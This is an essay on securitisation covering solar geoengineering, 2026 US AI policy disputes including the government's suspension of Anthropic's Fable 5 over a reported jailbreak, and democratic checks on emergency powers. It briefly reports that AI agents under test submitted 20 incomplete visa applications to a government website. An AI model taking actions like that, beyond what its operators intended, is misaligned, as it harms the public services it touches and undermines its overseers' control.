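The emergency argument for reflecting sunlight begins with the failure of other policies. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so even very deep cuts in emissions would not cool the planet quickly. If the climate began to change disastrously fast, reflecting sunlight might be the only way to lower temperatures within a year or two. In 2006 the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Paul Crutzen called the hope of adequate emission cuts a "pious wish" and urged research into the method. Three years later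 the Royal Society, Britain's science academy, recommended research into such a "plan B". Early estimates put the cost at only $1 billion to $8 billion a year, though Corry notes that these figures are contested.

In *Climate emergencies do not justify engineering the climate* (2015), Jana Sillmann and colleagues criticised the emergency argument for geoengineering. Scientists may not recognise a tipping point until the climate has passed it, and cooling might not reverse a change such as the collapse of an ice sheet. Reflecting sunlight could also disturb rainfall, and it would leave carbon dioxide in the air to keep acidifying the oceans. Other critics fear that the prospect of a remedy would weaken efforts to cut emissions. David Keith, a leading advocate of geoengineering research, also rejects the emergency argument. He prefers to start reflecting sunlight early and gradually, offset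 at most half of the warming, and stop when other measures have worked.

Supporters call geoengineering a plan B because politics has blocked plan A, but Corry adds that a plan B is useful only if politics does not block it too. He uses the term "security hazard" for the possibility that a technology meant to reduce a risk will create security problems that cancel out the benefit. He describes three ways this could happen.

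- **Conflict between states.** Governments might disagree about how much to cool the planet. China and India both depend on the monsoon but may want different changes to it. Corry considers a war unlikely, but thinks the negotiations could be as slow as those over emissions.
- **Blame for the weather.** Today's warming results from billions of actions that nobody intended as harm. Once a few governments controlled the sunlight, a country hit by drought could accuse them of causing it.
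- **Permanent management.** Sunlight and clouds would become something that officials regulate, perhaps through institutions that voters could barely influence.

The second danger does not require the technology to cause any harm. Suppose that the monsoon fails in one year out of ten without any intervention. The chance of at least one failure in the first decade of spraying would be:

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65, or about two in three

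Even if scientists showed that the spraying was probably not responsible, an angry public would have a specific government to blame. Geoengineering could thus give climate politics an enemy, which it has mostly lacked. Corry wants assessments to include these dangers, which most models leave out because they are based on a single planner for the whole world. He does not conclude that research should stop.

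Work on the technology has continued under very different rules. In May 2025 a British public agency announced £57 million for research, including small outdoor experiments. That year Florida made it a crime to release substances in order to change the weather or the amount of sunlight. In October 2025 Stardust, an Israeli-American company, raised $60 million from investors to develop a system that governments could buy.

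### When alarm leads to exceptional measures

The pandemic shows that a government can impose emergency rule without a human enemy, as McLaren and Corry acknowledge, and that voters will sometimes accept measures that restrict almost everyone. Carbon rationing differs because it combines a widespread burden with a benefit that comes late and is shared with the rest of the world.

| Measure | Who bears the burden | When results would show | What governments have done |
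|---|---|---|---|
| Lockdown in 2020 | Almost everyone | Within weeks, at home | Many imposed it |
| Tougher protest law | Mostly activists | At once, at home | Britain and several Australian states passed it |
| Carbon rationing | Almost everyone | Over decades, worldwide | None has imposed it |
| Solar geoengineering | People worldwide, unevenly | Within a year or two | None has used it |

The four measures suggest that politicians are more likely to act on existential language when they already have the police, laws or agencies to do so, when most of their own voters would lose little, and when they can soon point to a result. Four measures cannot prove a rule, but this pattern explains the failure of climate securitisation better than the absence of an enemy does. Under these conditions, politicians can act on a claimed danger much smaller than climate change, such as a blocked motorway,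 which does not threaten a nation's survival but which the police can clear the same day.

By this reasoning, solar geoengineering is the climate measure a government would be most tempted to adopt in an emergency. It would be fast, perhaps cheap, and would not require people to give up their cars. It would also be unusually hard to stop. If it ended suddenly while greenhouse gas levels were still high, the warming it had held back would return within years, so a parliament could not simply let the programme expire as Britain did with its coronavirus powers.

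## Artificial intelligence as a national security matter

On 2 December 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders told the US Senate that artificial intelligence (AI) was a "national emergency", but this changed no government powers. In June the US Commerce Department had forced two of the world's most capable AI models offline by sending one company a private letter, without anyone declaring an emergency. As with climate change, strong language was a poor guide to government action. With AI, however, two groups invoke survival to ask for opposite things.

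### The race claim and the loss-of-control claim

One group warns that a rival state, usually China, will build the most powerful AI before the United States does, and another warns that people will lose control of AI systems more capable than they are.

| | Race claim | Loss-of-control claim |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | President Trump, Vice President JD Vance, the heads of the government's AI task force, some AI companies | Researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Senator Sanders, some heads of AI companies |
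| Referent object | The United States and its technological lead | Humanity |
| Audience | Congress, federal agencies, allied governments | Voters, Congress, foreign governments, the AI industry |
| Measures sought | Fewer rules, faster development, wider military use | Limits on capability, a pause, a ban on superintelligence, an agreement with China |

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects examples of the claim that countries are racing to develop AI. At a Paris summit in February 2025, Vance warned that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". A month later, OpenAI told the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030".

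Company leaders also make the loss-of-control claim. Common Dreams reported that Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer and earlier a co-author of the proposal to deter AI projects by sabotage, warned in November 2026 that people might lose control of AI that improves itself. A company can, without contradiction, oppose rules that bind it alone and want rules that bind its competitors.

Those who make the loss-of-control claim are attempting what Buzan and Wæver call macrosecuritisation, since they ask rivals to restrain themselves for humanity's sake. Sears found that fear of a rival usually defeats such attempts. Jay Clayton, who leads the American task force, has used the shared danger itself as an argument for racing. In remarks reproduced in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), he said, "Not being first increases the identified, and unidentified, risks",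 and added that being first would help the country deal with them.

Whether that is right depends on four quantities. Let r be the amount by which racing reduces the chance that a rival gets there first, and R the harm if the rival does. Let c be the amount by which racing raises the chance that somebody loses control of AI, and H the harm if that happens. Racing is worthwhile only if:

r × R > c × H

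Suppose, for illustration, that racing cuts the rival's chance of winning from 50 to 20 per cent but raises the chance of losing control from 5 to 15 per cent. Then r is 0.3 and c is 0.1, so a rival's victory would have to be more than a third as bad as losing control to justify racing. Someone who thinks losing control means extinction will rarely accept that. Clayton's argument works best if racing adds no danger, perhaps because American developers are more careful than their rivals, though racing also leaves them less time to be careful.

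### From an extinction warning to renamed institutes

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. They named a threat to humanity but did not call for any specific measures, so the statement was only part of a securitising move.

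In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, coupled the race claim with a request for money and contracts. It recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as people at every kind of mental work. Congress can grant or refuse such a request by an ordinary vote.

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and directed it towards weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and away from bias and free speech. In June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining that people had used national security as a cover for regulation. The new names reflected each government's priorities, but both institutes kept testing advanced models. A year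 later Lutnick cited national security when he restricted an AI model.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a contract with the Pentagon. When the two sides tried to renegotiate it in early 2026, Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. After the talks failed, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth moved in March to designate the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued, according to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*.

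Congress created the supply-chain power to exclude suppliers through which an enemy might spy on or sabotage American systems. The Pentagon was entitled to want a supplier that imposed fewer conditions, but it could have bought from another company. Designating Anthropic under this power also pressured other contractors to avoid the company. Some lawyers predicted in March that the designation would fail immediately in court. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) notes that it was still in force in mid-June, and that courts give the government considerable leeway when it cites national security.

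### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same powerful model, in early June. Fable 5, the public version, had additional safeguards against misuse. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent the company a letter barring all foreign nationals from using either model, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone within hours. Rozenshtein (2026) says in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

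The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said a trusted partner had shown officials a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards that could make the model usable as a cyber weapon. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a demonstration that found a few minor, already known software vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. Officials did not publish their evidence, so outsiders could not judge which account was more accurate.

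The legal basis was also uncertain. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department privately inform a single company by letter that it needs a licence for a particular export. Officials had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation cited in the Fable letter concerns military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered nearly all foreigners everywhere. It is also doubtful that a chatbot's reply is an export of the chatbot. If a student in Brazil asks Fable to correct an essay, the student receives the corrected text, but the model stays on servers that Anthropic controls. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to such remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing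 law did not cover it.

The government could have replied that a foreign laboratory can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, so access may give away some of the technology. It could also have argued, Rozenshtein adds, that answers that help someone build a cyber weapon might themselves count as controlled technology. Either argument would more easily justify blocking certain users or answers than blocking everyone.

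Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Two days later a bipartisan group of House members asked Lutnick to justify the order, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, and on 23 June the company Legion Legaltech challenged it in court. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had promised to address security risks and to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that neither side explained what had changed technically.

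At the government's request, OpenAI also released its new GPT-5.6 Sol model at first only to partners that officials had approved, but it warned that such oversight "should not become the long-term default". For a few weeks the United States had something close to a licensing system for advanced AI, although Congress had never voted for one.

The order had a reasonable purpose. If Fable could have helped criminals break into hospitals or power networks, officials would have been wrong to spend months writing a regulation first. But a statute could allow the same speed and also require the government to give reasons, apply one standard to every company and hear appeals. Days before the letter arrived, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed a similar arrangement, in which the government could block a dangerous model after independent assessment, with protection against political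 favouritism. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) argues that a government opposed to broader safety rules may be left with only one-off private orders.

The case fits the pattern seen in climate policy. Officials already had a legal power they thought they could use, the direct burden fell on one company and its customers, and the result was visible the same evening.

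### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 President Trump hosted the heads of leading AI companies at the White House and announced that they had signed an accord on internal controls and outside audits. House Speaker Mike Johnson also took part, according to MeriTalk (2026). The commitments are voluntary, though Trump called them "morally binding".

On the same day, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which tells agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications (STL.News, *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy*, 2026). The order does not change any powers, but it makes the argument about limits harder to follow. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a future AI far more capable than people, whereas a ban on super intelligence in the government's new sense would also cover existing AI such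 as spam filters.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its chair is Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who oversees the country's spy agencies. In *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, DiMolfetta (2026) stresses that this puts an intelligence chief in charge of broad discussions about domestic technology and the economy. However, Clayton is not a career intelligence officer. He once ran the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, and has mentioned its methods as a model for AI.

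The three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who heads the federal personnel office. Vance and Hegseth are members, and Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside the government, according to Hindustan Times. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

The members of the Super Intelligence Force adopted their charter on 15 October, and their report is due 120 days later, around 12 February 2027. It must cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of too much regulation. The force also asked the president's science advisers for a study of cybersecurity, biological dangers and the control of AI models. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that, according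 to the White House, the members discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting.

The force's most concrete task is to build a system for companies to report break-ins, jailbreaks and similar incidents. In one earlier incident, AI agents that Anthropic was testing between May and August submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. Clayton said that companies are responsible when their products do such things, and that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat". The charter raises the possibility of legally requiring companies to report incidents.

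Including civil liberties in the report is better than leaving them out, but it gives citizens no new protection. Nobody can bring a complaint to the force, and none of the officials named above has civil liberties as a main responsibility. Congress did not vote on the accord, the executive order or the force. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the initiative lacked a lasting strategy authorised by Congress. A president does not need a law to ask colleagues for a report, so her objection will matter more if the force starts to impose duties. The White House has published few details about the force, so legislators have less to question.

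Kupor has used the race claim to oppose a general slowdown. According to MeriTalk, he told CNBC that no "magical kill switch" would stop adversaries from advancing if the United States slowed down. This is a fair objection to a purely American pause, but not to one that China also accepts. In the same interview he said that the government wanted to verify companies' safety claims, so supporters of the race claim do not always oppose oversight.

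### What the companies and Sanders proposed

On 30 November Amodei said Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model (one of its most advanced) in research to improve later models. He also called for a legal speed limit on AI that helps build its successors. The same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" (quoted in Phillips, 2026, *Call Me A Radical*). Under their proposal, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each new capability threshold.

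Altman and Brockman wanted shared standards so that cautious companies would not fall behind careless ones. The next day Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, illustrated the problem by announcing Ergo, a large model that anyone can download and modify. Ergo may be safe, but a company that waits six weeks cannot control what other companies release in the meantime.

Sanders spoke two days after the proposals. He and Representative Greg Casar had introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September, and he plans to reintroduce it in January 2027. It would permanently ban AI that exceeds people in most mental abilities or could threaten humanity, and would pause other advanced work until a new federal department sets safety rules. Offenders could face decades in prison, and the government could break up their companies, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented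 threat' and 'national emergency'*. Unlike Sanders's permanent ban, OpenAI's limits would rise as safety methods improved.

Sanders partly reasoned from the worst case, conceding that AI might turn out well but saying he would "be rather safe than sorry", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*. But he also cited Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI causes human extinction within a few decades. Ten per cent of 8 billion people is 800 million expected deaths, so anyone who accepts the estimate can justify drastic action without treating the danger as certain. Applying the ordinary rule would then mean estimating how far the ban reduces that chance, which might be only a little if developers in other countries carried on.

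Sanders also said that 81 per cent of Americans think Congress is doing too little to regulate AI. If so, the loss-of-control claim seems to have more support among the public than in Congress. Tony Blair's case for war in Iraq, by contrast, won a vote in Parliament without winning over the public. The comparison is loose, because people may want regulation to protect their jobs or keep their electricity bills down rather than to prevent extinction.

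### Why a senator cannot start an emergency

Under the National Emergencies Act, only the president can declare a national emergency, so a senator who calls something one is not invoking any legal power. Senator Sanders can introduce a bill and try to persuade colleagues to support it, but it has to pass like any other.

Even a presidential emergency declaration might not give Sanders the pause on research he wants. The main economic emergency law covers dealings in which foreigners have an interest, so it is poorly suited to stopping an American company's research at home. An emergency concerning foreign threats to communications technology has been in place since 2019, and Harvard Law Review considered whether it could have supported the Fable order. It was poorly suited to that order because it is meant to keep dangerous technology out of the country. A pause on research would therefore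 need a new statute.

By the 1998 definition, Sanders was politicising AI in the language of security, much as Ronald Reagan did with migration. Sanders said humanity was in danger, but he asked the legislature to pass a law. The penalties he proposed are harsh, but legislators can amend or reject them.

### Khlaaf and West on safety thresholds

Claims about an AI arms race and "existential" risks may do harm without any declaration of emergency if they change how much danger officials are willing to accept. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that this is already happening in military uses of AI. They contend that AI companies and AI safety organisations, citing these claims, have taken over the setting of risk thresholds (the levels of danger above which someone has to act) and loosened them.

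The standard of comparison comes from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on nuclear power. Starr proposed that the risk from nuclear power should never exceed about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the level of danger that people accept in everyday life, and that designers should aim far lower. He also argued that engineers should estimate how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, while elected representatives and regulators should decide whether the public should bear it. He thought that letting experts make that decision was a sign of an autocratic society.

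Starr also distinguished two ways of counting harm. The first considers only the total, so disabling 365 people for a day each is as bad as disabling one person for a year. Under the second, the concentrated harm to one person is worse. He thought that armies and autocracies lean towards totals, while democracies use both. A general who counts only totals could accept an unreliable targeting system because it shortens the war, even if its errors keep falling on the same few villages. Khlaaf and West add that military safety standards influence civilian ones, so a lower standard for a weapon could later affect hospitals or railways.

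Their argument about who should decide is strong. Nobody has told the public how resistant to jailbreaks a model must be before the government lets people use it. In June, officials and one company privately settled that question for Fable 5.

The claim that security talk lowers thresholds is less well supported. In the Fable case, officials cited national security to demand stronger safeguards than the company thought necessary. Khlaaf and West also treat the race and extinction claims as jointly speeding up adoption, although people who fear extinction often want to slow it down. If Hinton's lower figure of 10 per cent were spread evenly over 30 years, the annual risk would be about 0.35 per cent, or 3,500 expected deaths per million people, which is 35 times Starr's upper limit. Khlaaf and West would answer that the 10 per cent is speculation because no failure records support it. But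 nobody can show that advanced AI meets Starr's limit either, so the lack of records does not justify less caution.

During the Cold War, a few American officials decided in secret to build the hydrogen bomb, and the government was slow to tell people about fallout. The claim that elected representatives, regulators and experts openly settled American safety thresholds even then is therefore somewhat flattering, though it may be accurate for civilian reactors.

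### Does the race claim block regulation?

Abiri accepts that AI raises real security problems and asks whether removing rules helps solve them. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. If each country does this because it fears the others, he argues, all of them become less safe. He calls this "mutually assured deregulation", which is also the paper's title. He rejects all three premises on which the belief depends.

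| Premise | Abiri's answer | Difficulty with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Deregulation buys a lasting lead | The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months | A small gap in test scores can hide a larger one in use |
| Rules greatly slow innovation | Clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment | Much of the research concerns environmental rules |
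| A lead without safeguards makes a country safer | It spreads tools for disinformation and biological attack, and hastens AI that nobody can control | A country's rules do not bind foreign developers |

The argument for racing depends most on the premise that a lead would last. If a rival catches up within months, a country that has dismantled its safeguards has gained little. But a lead of a few months could grow if AI systems take over much of the work of improving AI, a process Amodei wants to slow down. Supporters of racing can therefore argue that a small lead would last this time. The same process would also give people less time to notice a mistake, so it strengthens the argument for safeguards as much as the argument for speed.

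Fast imitation also creates a problem for Abiri. If Chinese developers can soon match an American model, a rule that binds only American models will not keep a dangerous ability from terrorists for long. Some rules avoid this problem, such as requiring companies that make DNA to order to check whether a customer has requested part of a dangerous virus. This check works whichever country's AI the customer used.

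The Fable affair supports his second premise. No published rule set out the standard Anthropic had to meet, and the company lost its newest products for more than two weeks. A known standard might have done the company less harm.

Abiri's argument is only partly right as an account of politics. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, and supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose to China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure. That September, California passed a law that requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. New York passed a similar law, which takes effect in January 2027. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them.

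The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024 after three years of open negotiation. The Act bans some uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. The EU has since postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk uses, such as software that selects job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. European officials mainly cited the burden on business and the lack of technical standards. Governments therefore also loosen AI rules for ordinary economic reasons. Fear of China does not fully explain weak federal law in the United States, and lobbying and party conflict are likely causes as well.

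### What security agencies can contribute

Intelligence and defence officials should have a role in AI policy, though critics of securitisation can make it sound otherwise. A civilian regulator may not know which foreign spies are trying to steal a company's model, or whether a chatbot's advice on nerve agents would work. Testing for such dangers requires some secrecy, because a published test could serve as instructions. Anthropic says it spent weeks before Fable's release testing the safeguards with the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations.

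Companies also have an interest in finding their own products safe. An agency with its own experts can check their claims, and Clayton's position may help him connect an incident at one company with an attack elsewhere.

Security agencies are well placed to measure a danger, but under Starr's division of labour that does not entitle them to decide how much danger the public should accept. The British institute tests models and publishes some of its findings, but cannot ban anything. The Commerce Department, by contrast, judged the danger of Fable 5, chose the remedy and decided when the company had done enough.

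### The five tests

| Test | Fable 5 order | Accord and Super Intelligence Force | California's 2025 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Secret until the press published the letter; the evidence stayed private | Announced publicly, but with few details about the force | Yes |
| Open to dissent | Yes, though the company needed the government's approval | Yes | Yes |
| Authorised by a legislature | Only through a 2018 export law of doubtful relevance | No | Yes |
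| Reviewable by a court | Partly; the 2018 act excludes the usual review of agency decisions | Little to review, since the accord is voluntary | Yes |
| Limited in time | Ended after 18 days, when officials were satisfied | The force's report has a deadline | No, like most ordinary laws |

The Fable order does worst, although it was brief. Dissent was legal throughout, but a company may hesitate to criticise officials who can switch off its products, particularly if the Pentagon has already punished it over a contract, as it had here. Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, which made it harder to believe that the dispute was only about a software flaw.

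Most AI policy is still part of democratic politics. Candidates campaigned on it in the 2026 midterm elections, states are passing laws, and Sanders says that 46 of the 47 communities that voted on new data centres chose to pause or limit them. Whether a particular advanced model is safe enough to release is a narrower decision, but it may be the most important one, and it has moved outside democratic politics. In June a few officials and executives made that decision for Fable 5, and in his letter Lutnick looks forward to similar arrangements for later models.

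Other decisions were never under democratic control. Amodei delayed Anthropic's next model by six weeks because he thought it wise, and he could have chosen a shorter delay or none. Voters and legislators had no say in the delay or in whether Anthropic should train the model.

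## Keeping emergency action under democratic control

A government that discovers a dangerous AI training run may need to stop it within days, and citizens need a way to prevent the government from misusing that power. Whether a country can meet both needs depends partly on whether treating a risk as an emergency inherently damages democracy or does so only when legislators write bad emergency rules.

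### Does securitisation always damage democracy?

Wæver prefers desecuritisation, though he accepts that some situations may call for emergency treatment. Duck of Minerva's *Securitization Forum* explains that he combines Carl Schmitt's idea of security with Hannah Arendt's idea of politics. Arendt, a political philosopher, thought of politics as something free people create by speaking and acting together. If security means Schmitt's exception and politics means Arendt's common action, moving an issue from politics to security is a loss by definition.

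Claudia Aradau argued that securitisation is inherently negative because it speeds up decisions and turns groups of people into enemies. Roe (2012), in *Is securitization a 'negative' concept?*, replies that this assumes Schmitt's view of security, which nobody has to accept. Speed usually reduces scrutiny but need not abolish it. When the British Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act within a week in March 2020, the House of Commons dealt with a bill of more than 300 pages in a single day, yet members won a promise of a vote every six months on whether to keep the act's powers. The act also treated no group of people as an enemy.

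### Floyd's criteria

Rita Floyd thinks securitisation can be morally right. Her book *The Morality of Security* (2019) adapts the just war tradition, which sets moral conditions for starting, fighting and ending wars. She lists eleven criteria in *Symposium introduction*.

| Stage | Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Starting | Just reason | An objective existential threat, with a "sufficiently high probability" |
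| Starting | Just referent | The thing protected meets basic human needs |
| Starting | Right intention | The actor sincerely means to protect it |
| Starting | Proportionality | The expected good is greater than the expected harm |
| Starting | Chance of success | Securitising is more likely to work than less harmful options |
| Conduct | Proportionality | Measures address only the threat that justified them |
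| Conduct | Necessity | Measures are effective and do as little harm as possible |
| Conduct | Discrimination | Officials respect the relevant human rights |
| Ending | Timing | Emergency treatment stops when the threat has gone, or at once if it was never just |
| Ending | Action | The government ideally announces the end, and drops the language and the measures |
| Ending | Long-term aim | It repairs damage that could start the cycle again |

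A government that meets the five starting criteria may securitise but does not have to. Floyd holds that securitisation becomes a duty once ordinary politics has failed to remove the threat. She developed this view in *The Duty to Secure* (2024), where she also asks whether international organisations and other non-state actors can have such a duty.

Ian Loader, a criminologist who responded to Floyd in the same symposium, was surprised that she does not require the audience's consent. He points out that officials often deny they are securitising anything, so they may say her criteria do not apply to them. Floyd also leaves out legitimate authority, because she wants the theory to cover actors other than states. A sincere and careful ruler could therefore meet all eleven criteria without asking any legislature for a vote. The criteria help people judge whether a measure is right, but a democracy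 also needs rules about who decides.

### When the threat is only possible

Floyd expects few securitisations to pass, and says there may be no real example of one that does. The phrase "sufficiently high probability" makes extreme risks especially difficult. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that research at a group of laboratories will cause a pandemic that kills 10 million people, which is an expected 100,000 deaths. Closing the laboratories by decree would halve the risk, saving 50,000 lives in expectation, but would also delay vaccines, causing 1,000 deaths. The closure easily meets the test of proportionality, but 1 per cent is not a high probability in any ordinary sense.

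Floyd could let the required probability fall as the stakes rise, but then a large enough catastrophe would justify almost anything, even if it were very unlikely, as under the one percent doctrine. If she kept the threshold fixed, her theory would rule out some sensible precautions. Rataj, in a thesis on the theory, notes that officials are often very uncertain about an opponent's capabilities and intentions, so they can't easily check whether a threat is real.

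A better approach is to require stronger evidence for measures that do more harm or cannot be undone. Weak evidence might justify closing a laboratory for two weeks with pay for the staff, but it would not justify imprisoning them without trial, let alone bombing the building.

### Rules made in advance

Legislators can write emergency rules in a calm period, before they know which party will use them or against whom. Britain did this in the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. Ministers may make emergency regulations, but these lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case. No government has used the power, even during the pandemic, when other laws let ministers act with fewer votes in Parliament.

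South Africa's constitution requires 60 per cent of the National Assembly to approve any long extension of a state of emergency. In March 2020 the government instead declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute, and ministers extended it month by month for two years without a vote in parliament. Strict emergency rules achieve little if a looser law gives the government similar powers, so the legislature also has to close off that alternative.

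Time limits on emergency powers are hard to set. According to Balkinization (2023), governments usually introduce these powers over weeks, months or years, and emergencies seldom end neatly. If a limit is easy to renew, an emergency can run for decades, as in the United States. In Poland, by contrast, the president can declare an emergency for up to 90 days and extend it only once, by 60 days, with parliament's approval. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman objects that the emergency must then end regardless of what is happening in the country, which invites officials to break the law.

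### Ackerman's rising majorities

Ackerman proposes allowing renewal but making it harder each time, which he calls the "supermajoritarian escalator". The table applies it to a chamber of 435 members, the size of the US House of Representatives, in which the governing party has 239 seats.

| Period | Approval needed | Votes needed | Votes needed from other parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week, or two if the legislature is not sitting | None | None | None |
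| Next two or three months | Majority | 218 | None |
| Next two months | 60 per cent | 261 | 22 |
| Next two months | 70 per cent | 305 | 66 |
| Each later period of two months | 80 per cent | 348 | 109 |

After about half a year, just over a fifth of the members can end the emergency. This gives the president a reason to use the powers mildly from the start, because he will soon need his opponents' votes. Members who fear looking weak can vote yes twice and then vote no.

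Ackerman designed the scheme for use after terrorist attacks, when he thinks the government must visibly reassure a frightened public. He argues that even an atomic bomb in a suitcase would not let al-Qaeda replace the American government, so the danger is that the state will be "too strong in the long run" rather than too weak at first. He accepts that unlimited power may be a plausible response to a threat that could destroy the constitutional order.

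That concession could undo the scheme for extreme risks, since anyone who wants unlimited power would describe the danger as existential. A more useful test is whether the legislature can still meet. It may not be able to if missiles are about to land, but it can meet and vote if officials fear that a technology could become catastrophic next year, however large the possible loss.

The escalator has other weaknesses. If a danger lasts for years, 21 per cent of legislators could lose patience and end the emergency powers while the danger is as great as ever. A small party could demand unrelated favours for its votes. A simple majority could also move the emergency powers into ordinary law, as France did in 2017. In *The anti-emergency Constitution*, Tribe and Patrick Gudridge object to the idea of planned gaps in a constitution during which those in power may do what they think will save the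 nation. Ackerman's reply to this sort of objection is that, without such a plan, judges stretch the normal law in a panic and leave bad precedents behind.

### Courts, committees and inquiries

The internment of Japanese Americans shows how slowly courts can correct an emergency measure. President Franklin Roosevelt authorised it in 1942. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld the policy in an opinion by Hugo Black, a justice famous for defending civil liberties. President Gerald Ford formally withdrew Roosevelt's order in 1976, and Congress approved compensation in 1988. The Court did not say that *Korematsu* had been gravely wrong until 2018. The government did most of what Floyd's ending criteria require, but decades late.

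Courts do better when a law gives them a deadline and a narrow question, such as whether a measure fits the danger. The Belmarsh judges answered that question well, but only three years after the detentions began.

Oversight committees can examine secrets that officials cannot publish. Ackerman proposes giving opposition parties most of the seats on them. The opposition would nominate three candidates for the chair, and the governing party would choose one, which should keep out the most partisan candidates. The executive would have to show the committee every document immediately, and the committee would report to the legislature before each renewal vote, in secret session if necessary. Legislators could then tell the public the main points.

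Opposition politicians may still be afraid to end an emergency, because voters would blame them for the next attack. They may also be tempted to leak information that embarrasses the government. A constitutional rule also guarantees little. Ackerman found only one constitution, Ethiopia's, that creates a special body to inform the public during an emergency. It requires a board to publish, within a month, the names of everyone arrested. Ackerman calls Ethiopia's claim to be a democracy contestable.

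A public inquiry can hear evidence that was too sensitive to release during the emergency, but it is slow. The Chilcot report came out 13 years after the invasion of Iraq, when Tony Blair had been out of office for nine years. Ackerman would require a committee controlled by the opposition to report within a year of the emergency's end. That would be soon enough to affect an election, though some officials would respond by writing less down.

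### The case for deferring to the executive

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule think most of these checks do more harm than good. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007) they argue that a government which already uses its powers sensibly can increase security only by reducing liberty. They say that in an emergency the executive has the best information and can act quickly and secretly, while judges and legislators slow it down. Fear may distort officials' judgement, they argue, but it also affects judges, and it sometimes makes people notice a danger they had wrongly ignored. They also deny that emergency powers generally accumulate from one crisis to the next. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010) they add that elections and public opinion restrain presidents more than statutes do.

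Judges should hesitate to overrule officials about whether an attack is coming, especially in the first days. But officials who understand a danger can still choose a measure that doesn't fit it. The British government knew more about al-Qaeda than the House of Lords did, and still chose a power that exempted nearly half of the suspects. Elections restrain a government only on matters voters know about, so they could not restrain the secret collection of phone records. They also did little for foreign detainees, who had no vote.

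The evidence on whether emergency powers persist is mixed, since many pandemic powers ended while dozens of American emergencies did not. The executive may not have the best information about a technology that companies develop. A fair compromise is to defer to the executive for the first few days and require more proof from it as the weeks pass.

### Treating a danger as a problem between two sides

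Some dangers may not need to be treated as emergencies. Kivimäki (2025), in *Is Securitisation a Natural and Useful Response to Existential Threats?*, proposes "peacification", which means treating organised violence as the product of a bad relationship. This shifts attention from the security questions of who threatens us and how to stop them to what each side does that makes the other dangerous, which leads to dialogue, restraint and compromise.

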